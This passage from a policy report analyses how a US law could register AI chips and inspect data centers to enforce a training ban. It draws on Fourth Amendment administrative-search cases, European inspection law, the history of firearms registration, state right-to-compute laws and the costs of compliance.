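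The ruling is weaker support for monitoring chips than it first appears, because Frank Thompson, the lobsterman who sued, had conceded in the lower court that lobstering was closely regulated. The appeals court refused to let him withdraw the concession. On October 5, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear his case, which affects some 1,200 fishermen, according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court declines to hear the case of a lobster fisherman*. The Court left the ruling in force without endorsing its reasoning.

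In 2023, the appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi ruled against a federal tracking requirement for charter fishing boats. It treated charter boats as a separate industry from commercial fishing and found that they were not closely regulated. Many of the largest data center projects are in those three states, where a chip-tracking rule might be struck down even if the appeals court in Boston upheld it.

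In the reply brief in *Thompson v. Wilson* (2026), Thompson claims that appeals courts also disagree about *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which the Supreme Court held that attaching a tracker to a suspect's car was a search. Thompson wanted the courts to extend that protection to administrative searches. A regulator that clamped a power probe around an operator's cables would face the same argument. Hartz rejected a version of it because nothing in *Patel* indicated that *Jones* had changed the rules for regulatory inspections.

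The Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson* warns that the Boston decision gives any agency a model for continuous tracking with no judge and no end date. That criticism of the decision's breadth is fair, but a warrant for every reading would be pointless, and a fixed automatic check gives officials less room for favoritism or harassment than a visit does. Courts may therefore allow location checks on chips sooner than warrantless entry to the building. But the decision relied on how little the trackers collected, and a detailed power reading reveals much more than a location check.

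A New York case concerns automatic reports. The city requires car services to report each month the time and place of every pickup and drop-off. The locations are accurate to about three feet, according to the *Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2026) filed by Wheely, a chauffeur-booking company. Wheely sued and lost in April 2026, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules* (2026). By Wheely's account, the judge held that its industry was closely regulated and the reports were reasonable. She added that companies could in any case get precompliance review by suing the city in state court.

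The last holding would be very useful to a chip regulator, since almost any business can sue. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) objects that the reasoning is circular, because if the right to sue makes the rule constitutional, the lawsuit must always fail. The Chamber is an interested party, but this objection seems right. The Chamber also argues that a judge has nothing to review case by case when a rule demands every record forever. The appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Wheely USA Inc. v. New York* (2026). The same district court ruled the other way on Airbnb's customer records in 2019, so a law requiring usage reports should have its own quick procedure for objections.

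A state trial court in Albany addressed the third *Burger* condition in *Super Smoke N' Save v. New York State Cannabis Control Board*. It blocked unannounced, warrantless inspections of licensed marijuana businesses because the rules put too few limits on inspectors, according to *Court rules cannabis inspections violated Fourth Amendment* (Woislaw, 2025). Woislaw works for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which opposes such searches and represented Thompson. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that a court may block inspections under a badly drafted rule even when the product is dangerous.

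### Are data centers closely regulated?

To justify inspecting AI data centers without warrants, the government would first argue that illegal training is dangerous. In *Biswell*, the Court relied on Congress's own findings about guns and crime. Congress could similarly find that illegal training might cause a catastrophe. If that finding is right, an illegal model poses a far greater threat than a junkyard. Congress could also cite *Dewey*'s remark about nuclear power to explain why AI needs no long history of inspection.

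A detailed chip law would also be much like the law in *Burger*. The junkyard owner needed a license, had to record what he bought and sold, and had to let officials compare the records with his stock. Data center operators would have similar duties, and inspectors would copy serial numbers from chips much as the police copied numbers from cars. Anyone who bought a large cluster after the law took effect would know that it was subject to inspection.

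The government could also make a good argument that its inspections need to be unannounced. An engineer can stop a job and delete the encryption key to its files within seconds. The Court in *Biswell* worried that a dealer could move or hide guns, and computer records are even easier to get rid of.

Data centers, however, have operated for decades without close regulation. Most of the rules they face, such as building codes and pollution permits, also apply to many other businesses, as the hotel rules in *Patel* did. No state inspects AI chips. Hartz quotes another appeals court, which doubted that the government can reduce a business's expectation of privacy "by simply mandating those inspections", particularly in an industry that existed long before the rule.

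Data centers are also a general-purpose industry. Mining is dangerous even when the owner obeys every rule, but serving web pages or running weather forecasts is not. If dangerous training were completely banned, every compliant site would be harmless. The government could reply that an honest gun dealer is harmless too, and that inspectors visit to make sure the dealer is honest. That reply is stronger for a site with 50,000 AI chips than for a film studio with twenty.

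Courts will therefore pay attention to how the law defines the industry. "Data centers" is too broad, since most contain no large cluster. "Operators of clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents" describes a small group of companies that could quickly carry out a prohibited run. MIRI's draft definition, which starts just above 16 chips, would include university departments that resemble Johnson's kennel more than a mine.

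The answer may also vary by region. Hartz notes that three appeals courts treat danger as one factor among several, while a fourth seems to require it. Danger is probably the government's best argument, but the danger from AI is a forecast that experts still dispute, whereas miners' deaths made the danger of mining obvious. Congress would be asking judges to accept that forecast, though judges often defer to Congress on such questions.

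The exception seems plausible for the few companies with the largest clusters, especially any with a license to train advanced models, but weak for everyone else. Even the largest companies could win on the second *Burger* condition by pointing out that an *ex parte* warrant preserves surprise. A new regulator would have no record of failed inspections to cite in response. Congress should therefore write a law that works even if inspectors need warrants, and treat the exception as a fallback.

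If Congress treated registration as consent to inspection, that would probably add little to whatever power inspectors already had to enter without a warrant. In Kansas, kennel owners "conclusively" agreed to inspections when they accepted a license. Hartz let Johnson challenge this condition too, because the government generally can't make a license depend on giving up a constitutional right.

Resident inspectors are the hardest case, because a warrant for one inspection doesn't let an official stay on site. The government could negotiate their presence with a developer that wants permission to train. But an operator that only runs finished models might have to be closely regulated before the government could require it to accept a resident inspector.

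### When an inspection becomes a criminal search

A training ban would probably make violations a crime, as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would. Inspectors would then be checking compliance and looking for evidence of crime in the same building, but the relaxed warrant rules apply only to compliance checks.

Whether a search counts as administrative or criminal depends mainly on its purpose. In *Burger*, the Court accepted the inspection because it enforced a regulatory scheme, even though the inspectors were police officers and the owner faced criminal charges. In *Patel*, the Court described administrative searches as those whose main purpose is distinct from general crime control. It had made a similar distinction in arson cases in 1978 and 1984. Fire officials can use an administrative warrant to find out why a house burned, but once their main aim is to collect evidence of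 arson, they need a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that evidence of a crime is in that particular place.

If inspectors on a routine visit find an undeclared fiber line, they can record it, and prosecutors can use it as evidence. But if the FBI suspects a prohibited training run and asks the regulator to schedule a "routine" visit so that agents can look around, a defense lawyer will call the visit a pretext and try to exclude the evidence. Exclusion could ruin the prosecution, although it would not restart a run that the inspectors had stopped.

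Challenge inspections are a borderline case for entry without a warrant because they begin with a suspicion about one site. Congress addressed this problem for chemical weapons in the 1998 act that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under that act, an owner may refuse a routine international inspection until the government gets an administrative warrant. For a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause. A chip law could make the same distinction, but a weak tip might then not be enough to get inspectors in.

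Only about one in 60 buildings flagged by the power screening described earlier held a hidden cluster, which is unlikely to amount to probable cause for a criminal warrant. An administrative warrant under *Camara* might still be possible if the law required inspectors to visit every building that used much more power than its business would normally need. No court has tested this, and a bakery owner who never chose to enter a regulated industry would have a good argument against it.

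The Internal Revenue Service may not use its civil summons power against a taxpayer once it has referred the case to the Justice Department for prosecution. As a similar safeguard, a chip regulator could stop using its inspection powers to build a criminal case after referring it to prosecutors, while keeping a separate power to halt the training.

### A model inspection clause

Unlike S. 4214, which sets no entry procedure, a clause with a good chance in court would contain these rules:

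1. **Selection.** The regulator publishes a plan that sets how often it inspects sites of each size. A computer then picks sites and dates at random within the plan. Extra visits need a listed reason, such as missing chips or a failed location check.
2. **Warrants.** If an operator doesn't consent, a judge issues a warrant on proof that the site falls under the plan. The regulator may apply in secret and for many sites at once. Each warrant lasts ten days and allows forced entry if the operator refuses.
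3. **Review.** An operator may object to a demand for records, and a judge rules within 24 hours. Until then the operator faces no penalty for objecting, but inspectors may guard the records and ask the judge to pause suspicious jobs.
4. **Emergencies.** A senior official may order entry without a warrant if there is probable cause to believe that a prohibited run is under way, and the run would finish or the evidence would disappear before a judge could act. The official must justify the order to a judge within a day.
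5. **Scope.** Inspectors may examine chips, serial numbers, cables, power records and job logs. They need a separate warrant to see model weights, training data or the content of customers' work.
6. **Crime.** Visits based on suspicion of a particular crime need a criminal warrant, unless the emergency rule applies.

The first two rules address the objection in *Barlow's*, where the Court wanted inspections to follow a plan with "specific neutral criteria". The plan could follow the schedule Kansas used for kennels, which inspected those with a good record every 15 to 24 months and those that had recently failed an inspection every 3 to 12 months, though chip inspections would have to be more frequent. The batch application is a form of the area warrant that *Camara* allowed, but that decision still requires a reason that applies to each building. The application should therefore list every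 site and explain how each one meets the plan's criteria, which rules out a warrant for "all data centers in Ohio".

Kansas limited its inspectors to weekdays between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. That limit would be reasonable for a routine chip count, but not for every visit, because data centers run all night. The court in *Thompson v. Wilson* similarly reasoned that if officials could inspect trucks only during business hours, anyone with something to hide would drive at night.

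These are rough estimates of the delay that each rule would add:

| Step | Delay before entry | What the operator could destroy meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | None, since it happens in advance | Nothing |
| Batch of warrants for planned visits | None at the door; a day or two of preparation | Nothing, unless the list leaks |
| *Ex parte* warrant for one site | One hour to one day | Nothing, unless someone warns the operator |
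| Hearing on an objection to a records demand | None for entry; up to 24 hours for the records | Logs and keys, unless inspectors guard them |
| Emergency entry | None | Whatever staff can delete while inspectors are at the door |
| Separate warrant for weights or data | A few hours after entry | Files, unless inspectors control access |

A judge can issue an *ex parte* warrant very quickly. In *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), a Supreme Court case about blood tests for drunk driving, Chief Justice John Roberts noted that judges in one Kansas county had approved emailed applications in under 15 minutes. A data center application would be more complicated, but the regulator could prepare most of it in advance and keep a judge on call. The Court also held in *McNeely* that the natural loss of alcohol from the blood does not automatically excuse police from getting a warrant. A regulator that claimed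 an emergency whenever computer records were involved would probably lose for the same reason.

How much evidence an operator could remove also depends on the size of the site. If two people need 15 minutes to remove an eight-chip server, they can empty a site with three servers in 45 minutes. Ten pairs would need about 31 hours to empty a site with 1,250 servers. At a large site, the operator could therefore remove little of the physical evidence during a delay of a few hours, even with a warning. But the operator could delete logs and weights almost immediately at either site.

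The 24-hour hearing is riskier. A 28-hour run on 10,000 H100s that was already four hours old would finish within those 24 hours. The judge must be able to pause suspicious jobs until the ruling, and the regulator should have to identify those jobs and explain why they should be paused. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, pausing the whole site for a day would cost its operator $480,000. The law should compensate operators when the regulator had no reasonable basis for its request.

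Case law gives some support for securing the building while a judge considers a warrant. In *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001), the Supreme Court allowed police to keep a man out of his home for about two hours so that he could not destroy drugs before they got a warrant. Keeping people out of a data center achieves little if they can log in remotely, so inspectors would also need to block remote access or have the operator copy its logs to a sealed drive that only the judge can open.

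Under these rules, it seems realistic for inspectors to enter a data center within six hours of first suspecting prohibited training. That is fast enough to interrupt most runs on 10,000 chips, but not a run on 100,000 chips, which would take less than three hours. Inspectors could arrive too late to stop the larger run even if they got a warrant quickly, which strengthens the case for resident inspectors.

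### Unannounced inspections in Europe

European human-rights law would allow a regulator to move faster, because it does not always require a warrant. The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, including Britain, and its protection of private life and the home extends to business premises. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because French officials had raided construction companies without a judge's approval and with too few other safeguards. In *Delta Pekárny v. Czech Republic* (2014), the court found a violation because an unannounced competition inspection had neither a judge's prior approval nor an effective review afterward.

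In *Deutsche Bahn v. Commission* (2015), the European Union's highest court ruled that European competition officials may arrive unannounced without a warrant because the courts can fully examine the inspection afterward. If a company resists, the officials may need help from national authorities, and some countries require a judge's approval for that. Deutsche Bahn still won part of its case because officials had told the inspectors beforehand about a second suspicion that the inspection order did not cover.

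The Strasbourg court, like American courts, is also concerned about how much discretion inspectors have. In *Italgomme Pneumatici v. Italy* (2025), it found that Italian law gave tax inspectors almost unlimited freedom to decide what to search on business premises and how. The Albany court raised much the same objection to New York's cannabis inspections.

Europeans also rely on heavy penalties to deter tampering with evidence. After an unannounced inspection in 2006, the European Commission fined the energy company E.ON 38 million euros for a broken seal on a room where inspectors had left documents overnight. Large fines and court review after the inspection suit a ban on training runs that finish within a day. They protect an innocent operator less than review beforehand, because a judge who rules against an inspection months later can't make the inspectors forget what they saw.

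## What firearms registration law warns against

Congress can give inspectors much less power than the Constitution allows. In *Biswell*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted frequent, unannounced inspections of gun dealers, but fourteen years later Congress limited most of those inspections to one a year. It also barred regulators from building a register out of the dealers' records. The trade still looks closely regulated, because dealers need a license and must record every sale, but no federal official can look up how many ordinary rifles a person owns. A future Congress could weaken a chip law in the same way while keeping the registration requirement.

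### The 1986 act

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires gun manufacturers, importers and dealers to record each gun they acquire and sell. In 1978 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) proposed that they also send it quarterly reports. Congress responded by cutting about $4 million from the agency's budget and forbidding it to spend money on centralizing dealers' records. ATF had tried to collect the information without express permission from Congress, as energy officials did when they tried to survey cryptocurrency miners in 2024.

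The Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986 made the prohibition permanent law. Under 18 U.S.C. 926(a), as published on GovInfo, no new regulation may require dealers to transfer their records, or any part of the contents, to a federal, state or local facility, or establish "any system of registration of firearms, firearms owners, or firearms transactions or dispositions". The act also narrowed ATF's general power to make rules. According to the amendment notes in PolicyRisk's *Title 18 Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, Congress replaced what the agency "deems reasonably" necessary with stricter wording that omits the agency's opinion. These limits bind regulators, but Congress could still create a gun register by statute.

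The limit on inspections is in section 923(g). ATF normally needs a warrant, based on reasonable cause to believe that a dealer has broken the law. OMB.report's *18 USC 923 Licensing* gives the exceptions. Without a warrant or reasonable cause, officials may inspect:

- once in any 12-month period, to check that the dealer is keeping proper records;
- at any time, the records of a gun that investigators have traced to that dealer in a criminal case;
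- when they are investigating somebody else, or need to find out what happened to particular guns.

Congress added the second exception only in 1994, according to the notes that CustomsMobile reproduces. The yearly limit therefore applies to inspections meant to find problems nobody has noticed, the kind a chip regulator would need most.

Gun owners had reasons to want these limits. In 1982, a Senate subcommittee had complained that ATF too often prosecuted dealers and collectors for technical offenses. The fear of registration was older. In 1941, Congress let the president requisition property for national defense but ruled out registering guns that people kept for protection or sport. In *Congress Interprets the Second Amendment*, the gun-rights lawyer Stephen Halbrook counts both that law and the 1986 act among several congressional declarations of an individual right to arms.

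### Restrictions in the budget

Congress has added further restrictions through appropriations riders, which are conditions attached to spending laws. They attract less attention than a repeal and can be just as effective, because an agency can't carry out a duty if it may not spend money on it. This table includes the main riders and what a similar rule would do to a chip register:

| Restriction on gun regulators | Effect of a similar rule on a chip regulator |
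|---|---|
| No centralizing of dealers' records | It could not match sellers' reports with buyers' |
| No searching of closed dealers' records by buyer's name | It could not add up one owner's chips |
| No rule that dealers must count their stock | It could not calculate an inventory difference |
| Destruction of approved buyers' background-check records within 24 hours | It could not spot a series of purchases just below the threshold |
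| Limits on releasing trace data and using it in civil suits | Outsiders could not check its work or use its data in court |

The last restriction, known as the Tiahrt Amendment after the congressman who proposed it in 2003, still lets police use trace data in investigations. A chip register also needs some secrecy, so a version of this rule could be reasonable if it left auditors and courts with access. The restriction on counting stock would defeat the purpose of a chip register, because a data center, like a gun dealer, can have perfect records even when its stock is missing.

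### Tracing one gun

Suppose police in Chicago find a pistol at a crime scene. They can't look it up in a national database of owners, so the search goes like this:

1. They send the make, model and serial number to ATF's National Tracing Center in West Virginia.
2. The center asks the manufacturer or importer who bought the pistol.
3. It contacts that buyer, often a wholesaler, and follows the sales to a retail dealer. Each company has 24 hours to answer.
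4. The dealer finds the serial number in its records and looks up the form that the first retail customer filled in.
5. If the dealer has gone out of business, the center searches the old records itself, because closed dealers must send them in.
6. The center gives the police the customer's name. If the customer has since sold the pistol privately, there may be no record of the next owner, and detectives have to go and ask.

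The fifth step is the oddest because the government pays to store an enormous archive that it has deliberately made hard to use. ATF told a congressman that by late 2021 it held about 920 million records from closed dealers, most of them as digital images. Staff can't search the images by name, so they have to find the right dealer's files and page through them. In 2016, congressional auditors found that ATF had broken the rider on centralization by combining some closed dealers' electronic records, which it then deleted.

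The system still produces useful results. ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025* reports 654,879 trace requests that year. But a trace identifies the buyer of a gun that has already been found, and a chip regulator also needs to find all the chips that a known buyer has. For example, a tracing system would not reveal forty H100s in an office basement until somebody found one of them.

Gun law contains one small exception worth copying. When a customer buys two or more handguns within five business days, the dealer must report it. A similar duty for chip sellers would alert the regulator to bulk purchases, provided the regulator combined reports from different sellers.

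### A visit every nine years

In fiscal year 2025, ATF had 127,739 active licensees. Leaving out 49,984 collectors gives 77,755 businesses, of which about 52,000 were dealers and pawnbrokers. The agency made 8,472 compliance inspections. ATF had made more the year before with slightly more businesses to cover:

| | Fiscal year 2024 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensees, without collectors | 79,001 | 77,755 |
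| Compliance inspections | 9,696 | 8,472 |
| Average time between inspections | 8.1 years | 9.2 years |

So the legal maximum of one routine visit a year hardly matters to the average dealer, because ATF would have to make nine times as many visits to reach it. The cap matters for the few dealers that officials would like to visit more often, while visits to everyone else are limited by staffing. According to *Trump's ATF Boasts of Wins After Shift in Priorities*, published by Smoking Gun, a site critical of the gun industry, the agency lost 135 of the investigators who make these visits, leaving 722.

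Smoking Gun also reports that inspectors found violations in 44% of their 2025 visits. ATF's figures give that percentage only if one includes 881 businesses that gave up their license or had closed. Without them, it is about 34%. The most common violation, with 40,763 instances, was failing to keep accurate, complete and timely records of guns acquired and sold.

NSSF, the firearm industry's trade association, complains that ATF under President Biden punished dealers for clerical mistakes such as transposed digits in a serial number. Such a mistake can make a trace fail, though one can sympathize with a dealer who loses a license over it. In 2025 only 83 inspections, about 1%, ended in a recommendation to revoke the license. A chip regulator should likewise expect many wrong entries and few crimes, and let operators correct honest mistakes without a penalty.

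A chip statute could set a minimum number of inspections, as the mine-safety law does, instead of a maximum. A minimum doesn't guarantee funding, but it makes missed inspections visible and may give Congress some reason to pay for the staff.

### The register that survived

The United States has a national gun register, but only for certain weapons. The National Firearms Act of 1934 covers machine guns, silencers and short-barreled rifles and shotguns, and Congress later added weapons such as grenades. ATF calls its National Firearms Registration and Transfer Record the central registry of all these weapons. In fiscal year 2025, the agency processed about 1.5 million registration forms covering 5.8 million weapons.

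The 1986 act did not restrict this register because section 926(a) limits only regulations made under the Gun Control Act. The act also made the register more important by banning private possession of any machine gun that was not lawfully owned before May 19, 1986. Since then, registration has determined whether a private owner possesses a machine gun legally or can be imprisoned for up to ten years.

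This register is a much better model for chips than dealers' records are. ATF must approve a transfer before the weapon changes hands, so the register shows the current owner, not just the first. Because the weapons it covers are unusual, most gun owners never have to register anything, which has probably helped the law survive politically. The register does contain mistakes, however. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2007 that investigators often found mismatches between the register and a dealer's stock.

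Its legal basis has also become less secure. Congress wrote the 1934 act as a tax law, with a $200 tax on making or transferring most of the weapons. In 2025 it reduced the tax to zero for silencers and short-barreled guns, starting in 2026, but kept the registration requirement. Gun-rights groups sued, arguing that Congress cannot use its taxing power to require registration of weapons it no longer taxes. Congress could avoid that argument by basing a chip registry on its power over interstate commerce, since nearly every AI chip has crossed a state or national border.

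### When registration is a confession

Another defect of the original National Firearms Act was that the duty to register fell almost entirely on people who had already broken the law. People who had legally made or acquired a weapon the act covered, such as a sawed-off shotgun, were already on record and did not have to register it again. Miles Haynes was charged under this law in Texas with possessing an unregistered sawed-off shotgun.

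In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled that this registration duty violated the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from being forced to incriminate themselves. A person who properly claimed that protection could not be punished for failing to register or for possessing the unregistered weapon. The Court objected to a duty aimed at people whom the government already had reason to suspect of a crime, not to gun registers in general.

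Congress fixed the statute within the year. It moved the duty to register from the possessor to the maker, the importer and the person transferring the weapon. It forbade prosecutors to use the registration information, directly or indirectly, against the registrant for an offense committed before or at the time of registration, except for lying on the form. It also gave existing owners a month to register without punishment. In *United States v. Freed* (1971), the Court upheld the new version.

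A training ban could easily repeat the original mistake of firearms registration law. Suppose Congress outlaws private clusters above 16 H100s from July 1 and requires anyone who still has one on July 2 to register it. An individual owner could refuse, because registering it would mean admitting to a crime. The same problem would arise if only people with smuggled chips had to register.

Most large owners could not use this defense because corporations have no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court made even the sole shareholder of a company hand over its records. But a wealthy individual, or a researcher who has assembled a cluster in his own name, could still rely on *Haynes*.

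The safest order is to require everyone to register while possession is still legal, and to prohibit the largest private clusters afterward. The law should also copy the restriction on using registration forms as evidence. The short amnesty suggested earlier for the first chip census would then both encourage people to come forward and help protect the registration duty in court. Prosecutors could still charge a registrant with later prohibited training, or with past smuggling if they had evidence that did not come from the form.

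### Guns that people already owned

A duty to report new sales is relatively easy to enforce because sellers who don't comply can lose their licenses. Getting owners to declare what they already have is much harder.

New York's SAFE Act of 2013 required owners of what it defined as assault weapons to register them by April 2014. The state released the results only after a lawsuit. They showed that 23,847 people had registered 44,485 weapons, or roughly 4% of the total if the gun industry's estimate of about one million such weapons in the state was right. Compliance was very poor even though some of the remaining weapons didn't have to be registered, because their owners had legally sold them outside the state or altered them so that they no longer met the definition.

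Connecticut passed a similar law after the 2012 school shooting at Sandy Hook, with a deadline at the end of 2013. Owners registered about 50,000 weapons. The highest estimates put the total near 350,000, which would mean that one in seven was registered, though nobody had a reliable count. The state also wrote to some owners whose forms had arrived late, telling them to disable, sell or surrender their weapons. This penalized people who had tried to comply, while the state still didn't know who had ignored the law. A chip census should accept late forms, perhaps with a modest fine, as long as the regulator has no other evidence against the owner.

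Canada did far better on compliance and far worse on cost. A 1995 law required owners to register ordinary rifles and shotguns, with a final deadline in 2003. About 7 million were on the register when it closed, which was the great majority by the government's survey estimates, although critics believed that the real total was much higher. The government had promised that the firearms program would cost taxpayers a net 2 million Canadian dollars after fees. By 2002 the auditor general expected it to cost more than 1 billion by 2005. (That includes licensing the owners, so the register alone cost less.)

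The program never regained political support. From 2006 a Conservative government repeatedly extended an amnesty for owners of unregistered long guns, which weakened the register years before Parliament voted in 2012 to end it and destroy the records. Quebec sued to keep the records of its own residents but lost 5–4 in the Supreme Court of Canada in 2015. It then started its own register, and owners had to declare their guns again.

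Destroying a chip register would do more lasting damage. A later government that wanted to restore the ban would have to repeat the first census, with many more chips in circulation and owners who had learned they could wait out the law.

Chip regulators should nonetheless expect better results than New York's. An owner who doesn't register may already appear in the sellers' records. A public company has auditors, lenders and insurers who would object to an undeclared asset worth $50 million. The gun figures are a better guide to what small private owners might do than to what public companies might do.

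### The right to compute

Some legislators have begun to write protections for computing that resemble those for guns, starting with Montana in April 2025. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires state and local restrictions on owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The act defines a compelling government interest as one of the highest order that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. Computational resources include hardware, software, networks and almost anything else that processes data.

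The act probably wouldn't block a state chip register that only required owners to file a form. It applies to measures that restrict "the common or intended use" of computing resources, and a company that has reported 200 chips can use them exactly as before. A court might still decide that a long form with heavy penalties amounts to a restriction, but the state would have a good argument that it doesn't.

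A rule that owners may not switch on their chips until the state has registered them would be different. The act expressly includes permits, so Montana would have to pass the full test. Preventing a catastrophe isn't among the act's examples of a compelling interest, which include fraud and harmful deepfakes, but it could still count because the list is not exhaustive. (An earlier draft from the Montana Legislature accepted only public health and safety.) Narrow tailoring would be harder to prove. The state could defend a permit for 10,000 chips much more easily than one for 17, because for the smaller number it would have to explain why watching only the large sites was not enough.

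The act is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature could override it with a chip law, unless the courts find the same right in Montana's constitution. It therefore mainly affects cities, counties and state agencies.

It also can't stop a federal register, and it disclaims any attempt to preempt federal law. But a reluctant state could still refuse to help. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not make local sheriffs carry out background checks on gun buyers. Congress likewise could not order Montana's police to search for small clusters, which Scher and colleagues rely on domestic authorities to do. Federal inspectors would have to do that work themselves or pay states to help.

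Other states have moved slowly. Arizona passed a narrower law in 2025 that stops local governments from restricting computing power at a residence, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. New Hampshire's House rejected a constitutional amendment in January 2026, and lawmakers sent an ordinary bill to further study, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). An Idaho bill failed in committee.

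Ohio's bill has advanced further. A House committee approved it on June 10, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, but the full House had not passed it by August. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* threatens a chip register more than Montana's text does, because it protects "possession" as well as use and forbids agencies to enforce a restriction that fails the test. Its definition of a state agency excludes the General Assembly, so lawmakers could still create a register, but they would need to state clearly that the agency running it may enforce it.

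### How far chips resemble guns

A chip regulator has a legal advantage over a firearms regulator because the Second Amendment protects a right to keep and bear arms, while no provision of the Constitution specifically protects owning processors. Chips also belong mostly to companies, which can hire staff to handle the paperwork. If five companies hold most of the computing capacity, a regulator can learn a great deal before it needs information from private individuals.

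The political comparison is less favorable to a chip register, because the fears that defeated gun registers have some basis. New York City began registering rifles and shotguns in 1967. When it banned many semi-automatic rifles in 1991, the police used the register to send owners letters telling them to get rid of the guns. Some chip proposals include a similar step from the start. MIRI's draft, for example, would move clusters into monitored facilities. Anyone who supports that draft can't honestly promise that a chip register will never lead to confiscation.

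In 2022, California's justice department accidentally published personal details of about 192,000 people who had applied for permits to carry concealed guns. A list of chip owners would be shorter but more valuable to thieves.

Barkley and Chinault, who oppose compute thresholds, write in *Right to Compute Explained* that "Lawful computing should be presumed free" and that the government should have to justify any exception. They want the law to punish harmful conduct, such as fraud or sabotage, rather than restrict how powerful a machine can be. They warn that licenses tied to computing thresholds could make it illegal for universities, startups and independent researchers to train advanced models without permission. They also imagine a family whose home server the state considers too powerful. In *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, the James Madison Institute welcomes Montana's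 law as filling a glaring gap in AI lawmaking.

Critics reply that these laws may mostly help large corporations resist state and local rules, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*. That may be true in disputes over a data center's noise or electricity, but it doesn't address Barkley and Chinault's concern about researchers, who have fewer lawyers than Google and would find a license harder to get.

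Punishing harmful conduct instead of requiring registration works well when the harm is limited and a court can act afterward. It works badly for a model that could cause a catastrophe, because the weights may have spread too widely to be recovered by the time anyone misuses it. People who doubt that such models are possible will reasonably find this argument unconvincing, but their disagreement is about the danger rather than registration.

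Barkley and Chinault make a stronger case that a threshold, once set, can be lowered. They object that California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill aimed at the largest developers, would have made it easier to regulate smaller amounts of computing later. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, but a training ban would require lowering the 16-chip limit as algorithms improve, so registration could plausibly reach the family with the home server. A legislature could respond by requiring a new vote before registration extends to chips in private homes. That would leave a gap in enforcement, but it would give owners some reason to believe that a registration rule for data centers will not be extended to everyone.

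## What registration and inspection cost

A chip register costs money in four ways. Operators spend staff time on forms and visits. They may have to change their equipment, or stop chips that could be earning money. The regulator needs a budget. The rules can also do indirect harm, for example by leaking trade secrets or by making it harder for small laboratories to compete with large ones. (The benefits of the AI models that a ban prevents are a separate and probably much larger loss, which the country would bear even if checking compliance cost nothing.)

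### What the Commerce Department expected

The department estimated the paperwork for both of its 2024 proposals. It expected the quarterly reports on training runs and clusters to take 5,000 hours a year for all companies combined (Federal Register, 2024). It thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and described them all as well-resourced. If there were 15, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or two months of one person's time.

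That estimate is little help with a rule whose threshold is just above 16 chips. A company with 100,000 H100s already has compliance lawyers and software that tracks every server, while a biology department with three servers may have to give the form to a scientist, though it also has much less to report. One provision would have been especially annoying for small owners because it would have required companies with nothing new to report to confirm this for seven quarters after their last notification. A laboratory that sold its only cluster would have kept filing for nearly two years.

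Cost estimates become more uncertain when small firms are involved, as they are in the proposal on foreign cloud customers. The Commerce Department (2024) put the cost to American companies at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The lower figure is based on 25 affected cloud providers. The upper figure adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although the department thought most of them sold no cloud computing. The average cost per firm also rises, from about $11,000 to $93,000, mostly because of the time needed to check new customers and update written procedures.

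The department expected a typical firm to spend 274 hours learning the rule and setting up its identity checks, then 91 hours a year keeping them current. Firms with foreign resellers would spend another 184 hours. The department's estimate of the government's costs contains an error. It assumes that two officials would each spend ten hours on each of 500 notifications, at $102.30 an hour. That comes to $1,023,000, but the printed total is $409,200, which would be correct if each official spent four hours per notification.

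### What working regulators charge

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a budget of $971.5 million for fiscal year 2026 and charges $337 an hour for its professional staff's time, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news* (2026). PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees* reports that licensees' fees cover $818.8 million of the budget. The annual fee is $5,554,000 for a power reactor and $34,300 for a radiographer, who uses radioactive sources to examine things like welds. At the hourly rate, the reactor's fee would pay for about 16,500 hours of work, or nine full-time staff. Inspectors are only some of those staff, since the fee also pays for work such as writing rules.

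Drug regulation is far cheaper for each registrant. The DEA also sets its fees to recover its costs, as its *Registration and Reregistration Fees for Controlled Substance and List I Chemical Registrants* (2020) explains. That year it raised the three-year fee for prescribers from $731 to $888, according to Becker's Dental's *DEA prescriber registration fees to increase Oct. 1*. Labyrinth's *United States Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA)* lists a fee of $3,699 a year for chemical manufacturers. If all 1.7 million registrants paid the prescribers' annual rate of $296, the DEA would collect about $500 million a year. But $296 buys less than an hour of the NRC's time, which helps explain why the DEA knows so little about most of its registrants.

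The IAEA falls between the two. It spends roughly 150 million euros a year on safeguards and covers about 1,300 facilities and other locations, or about 115,000 euros each a year. It makes around 3,000 visits a year, at an average of 50,000 euros per visit if the whole safeguards budget is counted, including laboratories and satellite images.

### How many owners would have to register

There seems to be no public count of organizations with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI tracks who owns AI chips, but it relies on company disclosures and analysts' estimates, which contain little about university departments or small firms.

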